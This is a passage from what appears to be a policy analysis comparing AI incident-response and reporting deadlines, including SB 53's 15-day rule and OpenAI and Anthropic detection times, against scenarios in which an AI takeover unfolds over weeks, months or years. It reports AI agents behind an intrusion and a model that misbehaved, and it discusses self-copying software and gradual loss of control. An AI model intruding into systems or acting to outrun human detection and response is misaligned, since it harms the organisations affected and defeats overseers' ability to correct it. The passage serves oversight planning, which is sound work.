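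| OpenAI traces the intrusion to its agents | 9 days | 20-fold | nearly 3 months | 18 days |
| SB 53's ordinary deadline | 15 days | about 150-fold | 4½ months | 1 month |
| Anthropic finds the false tip | 72 days | takeoff already over | 21 months | nearly 5 months |
| Anthropic finds the January incident | about 7 months | takeoff already over | burst already over | 14 months |

If a takeover could happen within weeks, only the one-hour response and automatic blocking would be fast enough. Even an hour might be too long for software that copies itself, since the Slammer worm infected most vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A report within 24 hours would help only if the authority receiving it could act the same day. The longer deadlines would be useless, and people would have to rely on automatic limits set up beforehand.

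If the dangerous period lasted months, a company that noticed and stopped a problem within a day or two would probably be fast enough. OpenAI's nine days would be risky, because that time could bring three months' worth of progress, possibly including a new model, before anyone knew that the old one had misbehaved. The 15-day deadline would be too long, especially since it begins only after discovery. The 81 days between the false tip and Anthropic's call to the police would take up two thirds of the four-month burst. The White House accord took 70 days, so governments would need to agree in advance on what would trigger a halt and who could order it.

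If change took years, nearly all of these response times would be fast enough, including the 72 days, as long as people acted on what they found. Seven months would be uncomfortable but would still leave time to correct the system. Deciding what to do would then be the weakest part of the response. In the gradual loss of control that Christiano and Kulveit describe, people hand over authority step by step while every system does what its owner asks. No reporting deadline would apply, because there would be no incident to report.
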